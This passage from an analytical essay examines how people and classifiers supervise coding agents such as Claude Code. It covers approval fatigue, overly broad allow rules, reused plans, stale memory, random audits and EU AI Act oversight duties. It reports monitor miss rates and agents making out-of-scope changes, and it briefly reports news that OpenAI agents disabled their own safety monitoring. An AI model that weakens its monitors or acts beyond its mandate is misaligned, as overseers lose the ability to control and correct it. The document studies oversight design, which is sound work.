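4. If the action falls outside the mandate, the agent stops and the named person decides.

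Haryanto's example is a finance agent that may recommend spending only if the company has at least six months of cash. Suppose it has seven months of cash in the morning, and a large payment at noon reduces this to five. A hiring proposal that passed at ten o'clock would fail at two, because the program uses the new figure. The design also marks earlier recommendations as out of date when the evidence behind them changes.

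In auto mode, the classifier can override a soft denial if it concludes that the user asked for the action, and many of its misses occur at this step. Haryanto's design does not let a model relax a fixed rule in this way. In the deployment example, the rule could be that the target must be staging, so misreading the conversation could not let a deployment to production through. However, an urgent rollback would have to wait for the named person.

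The design is only a proposal, and Haryanto leaves several problems open. For example, the data might change between the check and the action, or two mandates might conflict. Fixed constraints also work only for limits that somebody can state exactly, such as a target, an owner or an amount of money.

Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a clear mandate helps. On the original tasks, 13 of Claude Code's 128 runs ended with out-of-scope changes, as did 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's. When the researchers added the limits to the requests and reran the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of Claude Code's runs that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. The agents received the limits as ordinary text, so the improvement came from stating the limits rather than enforcing them. The researchers took the limits from the answer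 key, whereas a user who wants some old files deleted would have to think of them first.

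## People as reviewers: what repeated approval does to attention

A user who answers permission prompts has to think hard about each one, even though they look much alike, while a user who states the limits in advance has to think hard only once. Norman and Shallice's theory gives a reason to doubt that people can sustain this attention to prompts. Approving is an action, so with practice it can become a routine that runs without the supervisory system, leaving the user approving prompts without supervising the agent.

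### How approval becomes a schema

Suppose a developer using Claude Code's Manual mode answers yes to fifty permission prompts in an afternoon. The keypress can run as a single unit, so it is a schema, and the prompt is its trigger. After enough repetitions, the prompt alone may supply all the activation the schema needs. Ach's subjects described the same change in their reaction-time task.

Safe and dangerous commands appear in the same box and differ only in their text, which the developer can approve without reading. Danger is one of Norman and Shallice's conditions for supervision, but somebody has to notice it first. A developer who meant to check each command but pressed yes anyway has made a capture error.

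If this account is right, people should miss dangerous commands more often as they answer more prompts, and do better on decisions that have no practised answer. But reviewers may instead miss dangerous commands because they don't understand them, or because they think reading each command isn't worth the time when nearly every request is harmless.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August the approval rate was 97%. Most of those commands probably deserved approval, so the rates alone can't show whether people were paying attention. A proper test needs a prompt that people should reject.

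### One dangerous command

Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

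| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers were also little use as a second check. They blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

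Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The theory would predict this decline. But a habit formed during the session can't be the main explanation for the misses, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or had little reason to care.

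Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers who saw it at different points, not a measured change in any one tester's attention. Those who had answered fifty prompts before seeing it may have been hastier all along.

The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a real database. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how developers perform at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison.

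A more basic problem is that the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of all prompts, which is close to the 5% of dangerous ones that testers blocked late in a session. The two settings differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. But if tired reviewers reject dangerous commands about as often as any others, their approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

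A review is also worth less when the reviewer catches fewer errors. In the earlier example, a $1 review of an action with an expected loss of $10 gained $8 because the reviewer caught 90% of errors. If the reviewer catches 17%, the gain falls to 70 cents. At 5%, the review saves 50 cents but costs $1, so the company would do better without it.

A company could use the same method on its own reviewers by occasionally replacing the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that cannot run. The company would then have a miss rate for its own staff and systems, which is more useful than one measured on paid participants from outside the company.

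### Lapses of attention in the laboratory

The results of an older experiment do not depend on whether people recognised the danger. Datta, Cusack and colleagues (2008) used Norman and Shallice's theory as part of their framework in *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity*. They showed 25 healthy volunteers a digit from 1 to 9 about every 1.15 seconds. The volunteers had to press a button for every digit except 3, which came up unpredictably about one time in nine.

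Participants wrongly pressed the button for 41% of the 3s, although they all knew what a 3 looked like. For the other digits, they failed to press fewer than one time in 2,000 on average, so someone watching them would have had little reason to suspect a lapse until a 3 appeared.

Datta and colleagues also recorded the volunteers' P300, an electrical brain wave that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and that researchers associate with attention to it. They compared the P300 responses to ordinary digits that came just before a 3, all of which required the same press. Measured relative to an earlier wave, the P300 averaged 0.92 when volunteers went on to make an error on the 3 and 1.28 when they held back. The half of the group with the weaker P300 over the whole task made errors on 47% of the 3s, compared with 32.5% for the other half.

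The volunteers' attention had apparently weakened before the 3 appeared. If the same happens to reviewers, they are already answering automatically when a dangerous prompt appears, and its wording has to regain their attention. However, the brain signal is only correlated with the errors and may not reflect their cause.

The task also differs from reviewing an agent's work. Digits appeared at a fixed pace and the volunteers had to respond quickly, whereas a reviewer can take their time over a permission prompt, which should make the job easier. But far fewer than one prompt in nine involves a dangerous command, so the reviewer gets more practice at saying yes between the cases that matter.

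### Approving less and interrupting more

Many users deal with the prompts by turning them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, so no classifier took over when a user stopped approving actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of turns are shorter than about 45 seconds.

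The rise in auto-approval could mean that people become less vigilant as they come to trust the agent. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which supports this. The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. But nobody knows how many of those turns needed an interruption, so the figure doesn't show neglect.

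Interruptions would increase somewhat even if people paid as much attention as before, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by answering no and have to interrupt instead. This change alone probably can't explain the whole rise, since users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

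The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

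Most of this is steering, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage. Stopping a dangerous action is not a separate category. A user who often interrupts to keep the work on course could still miss a command that deletes a database.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents need less correction, so it is hard to judge vigilance by counting interventions, and this drop doesn't prove that staff became less attentive.

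The evidence suggests that people really do change how they supervise, but their attention can still lapse while they watch. Datta and colleagues chose a long, monotonous task because it gives people few cues to stay alert, and an agent's scrolling output can be just as monotonous. Watching also works best for mistakes that develop slowly. A person may notice over several minutes that an agent is rewriting the wrong module, but a deletion can finish before anyone can stop it.

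Software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test the result before releasing it. Even so, on Anthropic's public API, where customers run their own agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals but only 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Prompts and plans

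People are much less passive about plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. The theory can explain this difference, because planning is one of the five conditions that call for supervision. Each plan is different, so users have no practised answer. A plan also describes the work in terms of what the user wants, which is easier to judge than a shell command.

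People may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, and the plans may contain more to object to, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't mean that people catch thirteen times as many mistakes in plans.

Attention to a plan does not guarantee independent judgement either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

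Both options were reasonable, so the specialists weren't wrong to agree, and they might well have refused a harmful plan. But the result is a warning for anyone who moves review from commands to plans, because someone who discusses a plan at length may still approve whatever the agent preferred. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found that expertise gave some protection. Among 20 professionals doing the same data-science assessment with an agent, those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output, but they finished less.

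Nobody can give that much care to everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read all their agents' output.

If a developer has ten minutes to review a session with 200 tool calls, dividing the time evenly allows three seconds per call, which is enough to press a key but not to check a deployment. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. A session of this size would contain one or two such calls at that rate, so the developer could spend several minutes on the plan and a few more on each irreversible call. Something else would have to identify those calls, and a classifier will miss some. But the classifier in the August study missed far fewer dangerous commands than the testers did, and developers are less likely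 to approve prompts out of habit when they rarely see them.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees few prompts still has to find out what the agent has been doing. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They argue that effective oversight has four requirements:

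- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- **Observation** of its steps as well as its output
- **Control** over its permissions and direction
- **Intervention** in time to matter

Intervention depends on the other three, yet companies that build agents give it the most attention. Passi and Singh point out that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

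One laboratory case shows how a competent reviewer can approve bad work. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached the result.

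The records that would reveal such a shortcut can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log came to 7,230 words.

The lead scientist in the laboratory had a quicker check for another task, involving a fly's leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both on one graph. If the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. The check couldn't catch every error, and one that shifted every label by one video frame left the graph looking plausible. But the check directed his attention to something that had to be true if the analysis was sound.

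A permission prompt could do the same for a deployment by showing the target the user asked for beside the target in the agent's call. When the two differ, the prompt would also look different from the routine one, so it would match the trigger for pressing yes less closely. This is only a design idea, and developers would have to test whether people notice the difference after fifty ordinary prompts.

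Passi and Singh also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures become harder to notice. This fits the theory, since each uneventful approval is more practice at approving. However, their fieldwork does not measure this. The scientists they observed mostly examined agents' work after the agents had finished, and evaluating agents was their job, so they probably checked more than a developer with a deadline would.

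### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already recognises the problem of overreliance. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge to:

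- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk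 merely because it can delete files.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, which leaves room for the kind of oversight Anthropic recommends in its February study. Anthropic warns there that requiring approval for each action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The Article also sets no maximum miss rate. Awareness of automation bias may help less than the Article seems to assume, because a person can know about a habit and still act on it when their attention lapses.

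For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer helps less if both approve by habit. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their errors were independent, together they would catch about 25%. A provider who relied on prompts alone would have trouble calling that effective oversight.

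## How routine actions escape review

Adding a second reviewer doesn't help if a tool call is never sent for review. In Claude Code and Codex, most calls run without review because somebody has classed them as routine, and a dangerous call can be classed that way by accident. The permission may be too broad, a stored plan may rest on facts that have changed, or the action may now have a different effect. Several harmless steps can also add up to harm, and a gate can accept an old approval as if it were current. Norman and Shallice expected errors in such conditions because, in their theory, nothing monitors an action that starts without the supervisory system.

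### Permissions that are too broad

Norman and Shallice suggested that a schema's threshold might fall with use. An allow rule is more abrupt, because a single decision removes the threshold for every matching call.

Suppose a developer is tired of approving small Python scripts that reformat data, and writes a rule that allows every command starting with "python". A Python program can also delete files, change a database or start other programs, so the rule covers almost anything the agent might do from the command line. Months later, the agent writes a script to remove duplicate customer records and defines "duplicate" too loosely. The script runs without an approval prompt and deletes records that weren't duplicates.

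Such rules are common. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, which are nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half of those users had, or roughly a quarter of all active users.

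Many users had gone further. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

Claude Code applies allow rules before it runs the classifier, so the classifier never receives a command that a rule already allows. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest rules, which would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Anthropic's list of suspended rules covers those that allow every shell command, every script in a language such as Python or Node, or any script started through a package manager. Anthropic acknowledges that the list will always be incomplete.

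Setting the rules aside in auto mode sends more calls through the classifier, which takes time and sometimes blocks a harmless call. The protection also ends when the user leaves auto mode, because Claude Code keeps the rules and applies them again in other modes. Giving each rule an expiry date would help. A developer with 20 narrow rules that each expired after 30 days would have only about 20 extra prompts to answer a month, but might renew every rule out of habit.

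### Plans that run without fresh reasoning

In Norman and Shallice's theory, practice joins small schemas into larger ones that can stay in control for longer. Developers get a similar effect by storing and reusing an agent's plan or a whole series of tool calls.

Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, cut the delay by 93% by reusing plans. They estimate that about 30% of requests to personal assistants are the same as earlier ones or similar to them. Their system removes details such as places and dates from a request, then looks for an earlier request of the same type with similar wording. A plan for booking a ticket from Hefei to Beijing can then be reused for a trip from Changsha to Shanghai.

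Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, reduce each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation", and reuse a plan only if the keyword matches exactly. A small model then adapts the plan to the new task. This cut costs by 50% and delay by 27% on average, while keeping about 97% of the accuracy. Looser matching lowered costs further but led to more mistakes. On a set of financial questions, the loosest setting reduced the cost from $1.86 to $0.93 and accuracy from 85.5% to 77%.

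Both methods compare requests, but whether a plan is safe also depends on the state of the world. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of asking for the status of a work order. The question stays the same, but the right answer changes when someone closes the order.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Good to Go*, remove the model from repeated runs. Their system records the tool calls the agent makes the first time it does a scheduled task, such as logging the weather. It then repeats those calls with the current time and data filled in. For tasks scheduled anywhere from every five minutes to once a day, this method used 93% to 99.98% fewer tokens a month. In 100 repetitions of one task, the sequence of calls never varied.

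That consistency is useful only while the sequence remains correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not check whether a tool's output still means what it meant when the sequence was recorded, and that it preserves any poor choices the agent made on the first run. They leave checks before individual steps to future work.

### Checking a plan before and during use

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that checks each step even when it repeats a task. After an agent completes a task on a phone, computer or website, the system turns the run into a small program. Before every tap or click, the program checks that the screen is in the right state, for example that the form for a new contact is open. If it isn't, the full agent takes over. This is fairly close to Norman and Shallice's division of labour. Successful repetitions were 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the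 task again.

A program can pass all these checks and still fail. One of Li's programs filled in the contact form and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared in the address book. PreAct therefore runs each new program once from a clean start and stores it only if a separate evaluator confirms the result. The table shows how the number of solved tasks changed between the first and second attempts, with and without this test.

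| Platform | Number of tasks | Change with the test | Change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Desktop | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Website | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

On the website, the test rejected most of the programs, so PreAct had nothing to run in those cases. When Li let the agent start from scratch instead, the loss shrank from 4 tasks to 1. Checking individual steps made less difference, about two-thirds of a task on the phone, probably because little went wrong on the screen during these short tasks.

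Testing a program took about 1.6 times as long as the original task on the phone, and about 2.2 times as long on the desktop. Testing is also unsafe for some of the most important actions, because testing a program that sends a payment means sending the payment again. Li suggests a read-only check of the result or a trial in an isolated copy of the system.

A single successful test may also be too little evidence that a program will work on other inputs. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) describes programs built from one run and tested with that run's original inputs. A program that always uses the first customer's account number would pass such a test but fail for the second customer.

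### When nothing announces the change

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) measures what happens when stored information goes out of date without warning. In its main example, an agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and stores the result. The number later passes to someone else. The next time the user asks the agent to pay the friend, the agent skips the lookup and sends the money to the old account.

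Researchers built 787 tasks from simulated apps for payments, messages, music and files, and ran each task six times. After the third run, they changed the relevant records without telling the agent. They compared an agent with no memory, one that reused its notes without checking them, and one that first checked the facts behind each note. For a payment, the third agent would look up the number again and confirm that it still led to the same account.

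| | Tasks solved after the change | Cost per solved task | Actions on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.9% | 219 | 1 of 849 |
| Memory without checks | 18.4% | 379 | 143 of 849 |
| Memory with checks | 70.6% | 163 | 1 of 849 |

The first two columns cover 700 of the tasks, and the cost combines model use with lookups. The last column covers only tasks that required an action such as a payment. On those tasks, the agent with unchecked memory had the highest success rate, at 43.3%, followed by the agent that checked, at 40.6%, and the one with no memory, at 37.1%. A developer who looked only at completed tasks would have chosen the agent with unchecked memory, even though it acted on the wrong target in one run out of six.

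Ren and Zhang also explain when a check is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the stored plan still holds, F the cost of solving the task afresh, R the cost of reusing the plan and C the cost of the check. Checking is cheaper than starting afresh if:

C < p·(F − R)

Suppose a fresh solution costs 30 cents, reusing a plan costs 1 cent and checking it costs 5 cents. If the plan still holds nine times in ten, the right-hand side is about 26 cents, so the check saves about 21 cents per task. If it holds only one time in ten, the right-hand side is about 3 cents, less than the check costs, so the agent should start afresh. Reusing the plan unchecked would cost only 1 cent, but the formula leaves out the damage from a payment to the wrong person.

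One limitation is that the researchers wrote the checks by hand for most of these tasks. In a smaller comparison, a model wrote its own checks, and the agent solved 69.3% of tasks after the change and took no actions on the wrong target. A quick check can also miss a change. For example, to confirm a user's most-played song, the system rechecks only the top few songs, so it would miss one that jumped to first place from far down the list. When an answer depends on many facts, checking them all can take as much work as starting again.

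*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) deals with agents whose memory is up to date but whose plan is older than the update. For example, an agent may plan to reset a server that its notes describe as a test machine. If a colleague then puts the server into production and updates the notes, the plan still includes the reset. The proposed system compares the plan with the current notes just before a protected action. If they disagree, it requests a new plan, and if the new plan is already out of date, it blocks the action.

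In *AgenticCache* (2026), agents that move and carry objects start a stored plan immediately instead of waiting for it to be checked. A model checks the plan in the background and corrects it for next time. This is reasonable when a mistake can be easily undone, such as by putting a box back, but not when the agent is sending money.

### A familiar action in a changed setting

An action can become dangerous even if the agent works out each step afresh, with no stored plan. Suppose an agent sends new code to the team's repository every evening with the same command, which an allow rule covers. On Thursday, a colleague makes the repository public so that customers can report faults. That evening, the agent sends code containing customer data, which anyone can now read.

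Because the command hasn't changed, neither a record of earlier calls nor a rule that matches its wording would flag it. Norman and Shallice describe practice as improving the match between trigger conditions and the situations a person meets, but a feature that never varied during practice may never become one of those conditions. The repository had always been private, so nobody had a reason to make the rule depend on that.

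Anthropic has dealt with this case. In auto mode, Claude Code now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before sending the code, and the classifier uses the result. The check requires one extra lookup, but it works only because somebody realised that the destination mattered. It would not help if a colleague changed the script behind the usual test command so that it also cleared a shared database.

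A more general remedy is to attach conditions to each allow rule. The rule for the evening command could apply only while the repository is private. *SkillHarness* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer. It activates a stored skill only if the skill's safety conditions hold, and it stops repeating a routine after several failures in a row.

Too many conditions would defeat the rule's purpose. In one of Ren and Zhang's simulations, a check that covered the whole state of the system rejected 41.3% of answers that were still correct. A check limited to the facts each answer depended on rejected 2.7%. The rule for the evening command should therefore depend on who can read the repository, not on how many files it contains.

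### Harmless steps that add up

Imagine an agent that restocks a shop and may place orders of up to $10,000 without approval. It finds that coffee is running low and orders $9,000 worth. The warehouse records new orders only once a day, so when the agent checks again an hour later, the stock still looks low and it orders again. After five such orders, it has spent $45,000 without needing approval for any of them.

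Norman and Shallice's theory gives a reason to expect such errors, because contention scheduling cannot combine information from separate schemas. A gate that judges one call at a time has the same limitation.

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) compare this weakness to people's failure to consider the overall effect of small, innocuous actions. They propose two safeguards, which they did not test. A separate model could monitor the plan for dangerous combinations, and agents could consider all the proposed actions together, including what would happen if one failed.

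A running total would be enough for the coffee orders. If the $10,000 limit applied to all orders for the same product in one day, the second order would go to a person for review. This check is simple and reliable, but somebody has to decide in advance what to add up. A running total wouldn't help with an agent that copies customer records into a folder to test a report, then publishes the folder on the company's website an hour later.

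Catching that mistake requires a reviewer that can see both steps. OpenAI describes a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. Auto mode's classifier also receives most of the earlier calls, so it might connect the two steps, but only if the second step is sent to it.

Reading the whole session takes longer as the session grows. In a session of 200 calls, a monitor that reread everything after each call would read 20,100 entries. Rereading after every 20 calls would reduce that to 1,100, but up to 19 calls could run before the next check. A sensible compromise would be to reread the session before any call that sends data out or can't be undone.

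Discovering a problem after the agent has acted is a poor substitute for reviewing the action first. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that erasing an agent's recent messages doesn't reverse what it has done. The proposed procedure works backwards to find where the agent left its task, then lists the changes the agent has made since. Some of those changes need a further action or a person to correct them.

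### An old approval read as consent

Ach's subjects practised a reaction-time task until the signal triggered the response, but they still felt that they were acting as they had decided. Norman and Shallice explained that the decision had come earlier, when the supervisory system activated the schema for the response. One decision can therefore govern many later actions without anyone making it again.

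In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its test of auto mode, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved. In some cases, the user's request was too general. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Someone who lets an agent delete one old branch of the code has not approved deleting a colleague's branch later that day.

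The classifier missed about nine of the real cases in that test, so the pattern may rest on very few examples. But the pattern is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that Claude Code's checker approved far fewer out-of-scope actions when the request included explicit limits.

Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A designer could instead have a fixed rule, rather than the classifier, check consent for the most serious actions. The gate would record the exact action, target and expiry time of each approval. The rule would compare the next call with that record, so permission to delete one branch would never cover another.

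The user would see more prompts. If the gate prompted the user about every call that the fast filter flagged, it would do so about 850 times in 10,000 harmless calls. If it prompted the user only about irreversible actions, which made up about 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's February data, it would do so at most 80 times. The user could prevent many of those prompts by naming the targets in the original request.

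ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

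### Whether practice overrides goals

These comparisons with habit assume that practice can make people act against their own goals. The experimental evidence for this is weaker than everyday slips suggest. Rats trained for a long time may keep working for a reward they no longer want. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reports five experiments that failed to produce the same effect in people. Longer training did not make people less responsive when an outcome lost its value.

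Hardwick and colleagues (2019) suggest a possible reason why routine actions escape review in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*. For four days, people practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols. The researchers then changed the correct keys. Participants learned the new arrangement easily, but when they had to respond about 300 to 600 milliseconds after a symbol appeared, they often pressed the old key. The researchers concluded that the symbol makes people prepare the habitual response, which they can replace with the correct one if they have enough time.

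Repetition alone may not make a reviewer approve a dangerous command. The reviewer probably also has to be hurried or inattentive, as Norman and Shallice's account of lapses would predict. A permission prompt can wait, so a short delay might help a reviewer who knows what to look for, though it would do little for one who doesn't recognise the danger.

A delay would not change what an allow rule permits, because the software runs a matching call however much time is available. A person acting from habit still has a goal that can correct the action. The routes that depend on stored permissions and plans would therefore exist even if people never made capture errors.

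### When skipping review is the purpose

An agent developer might reply that routine actions are meant to escape review, and Norman and Shallice would partly agree. They presumed that the whole system of action "refines itself through experience" and so needs less supervision over time. A person who had to attend to every step while walking could hardly hold a conversation, and an agent that asked permission before opening each file would not save its user any time.

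The reply holds for most tool calls, but in the theory, people need less supervision because practice has improved the action. Its schema has fewer gaps and trigger conditions that fit the situation better. An allow rule reduces supervision without improving the action. The agent's hundredth Python script is a different script from its first, so it may be no safer.

Checking conditions also need not cancel the savings from skipping most of the reasoning. In the version of Ren and Zhang's tasks where nothing changed, memory with checks cost about 5% more per solved task than memory without checks, and 58% less than no memory. Agents with checked memory solved slightly fewer tasks than those with unchecked memory, 80.7% compared with 83.4%, partly because the checked memory discarded valid notes whenever an agent ran out of time.

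Saving a few cents may be a good reason to skip a check on edits that a user can undo, but it is a poor reason to skip one on actions that are both routine and dangerous. A designer who wants some actions to bypass review should state which ones, under what conditions, and how anyone would find out if the choice was wrong.

### Auditing what nobody reviewed

One way to find out is to check a random sample of the actions that ran without review. Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 routine actions a day, 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful, and staff review 500 the next morning. About 50 harmful actions run each day, but the sample contains only half of one on average. The probability that it contains at least one is:

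1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

So the audit finds at least one harmful action on about 39% of days and none on the other 61%, even though about 50 run every day. The table shows how these percentages depend on the sample size.

| Actions reviewed per day | Harmful actions found per day, on average | Days with at least one found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |

At one minute per action, 500 reviews take just over eight hours and 3,000 take 50 hours. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, reviewers auditing 500 actions daily would find a harmful one on about 7% of days.

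A random audit is better at measuring the problem than at catching individual cases. Over 30 days, reviewers who made no mistakes would check 15,000 actions and find about 15 of the 1,500 harmful ones, or 1%. That is enough to estimate that the rate of harmful actions is between about 0.6 and 1.6 per 1,000, so the company could judge whether a new allow rule had greatly increased it.

Staff could catch more harmful actions by concentrating their reviews on the actions with the highest stakes. Suppose 40 of the 50 daily harmful actions are among 2,000 that change production systems or send data outside the company. If staff review 400 of those and 100 of the rest, they find about eight harmful actions a day instead of one every two days. But among the other 48,000 actions, they would find a harmful one only about once every seven weeks, so they would be slow to notice if they had misjudged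 which actions were dangerous.

When staff find an action that should have been reviewed, they can do more about it if the log records why it ran without review. For example, if they discover that an agent published customer records under an allow rule from last spring, they can suspend the rule and search for every other call it let through.
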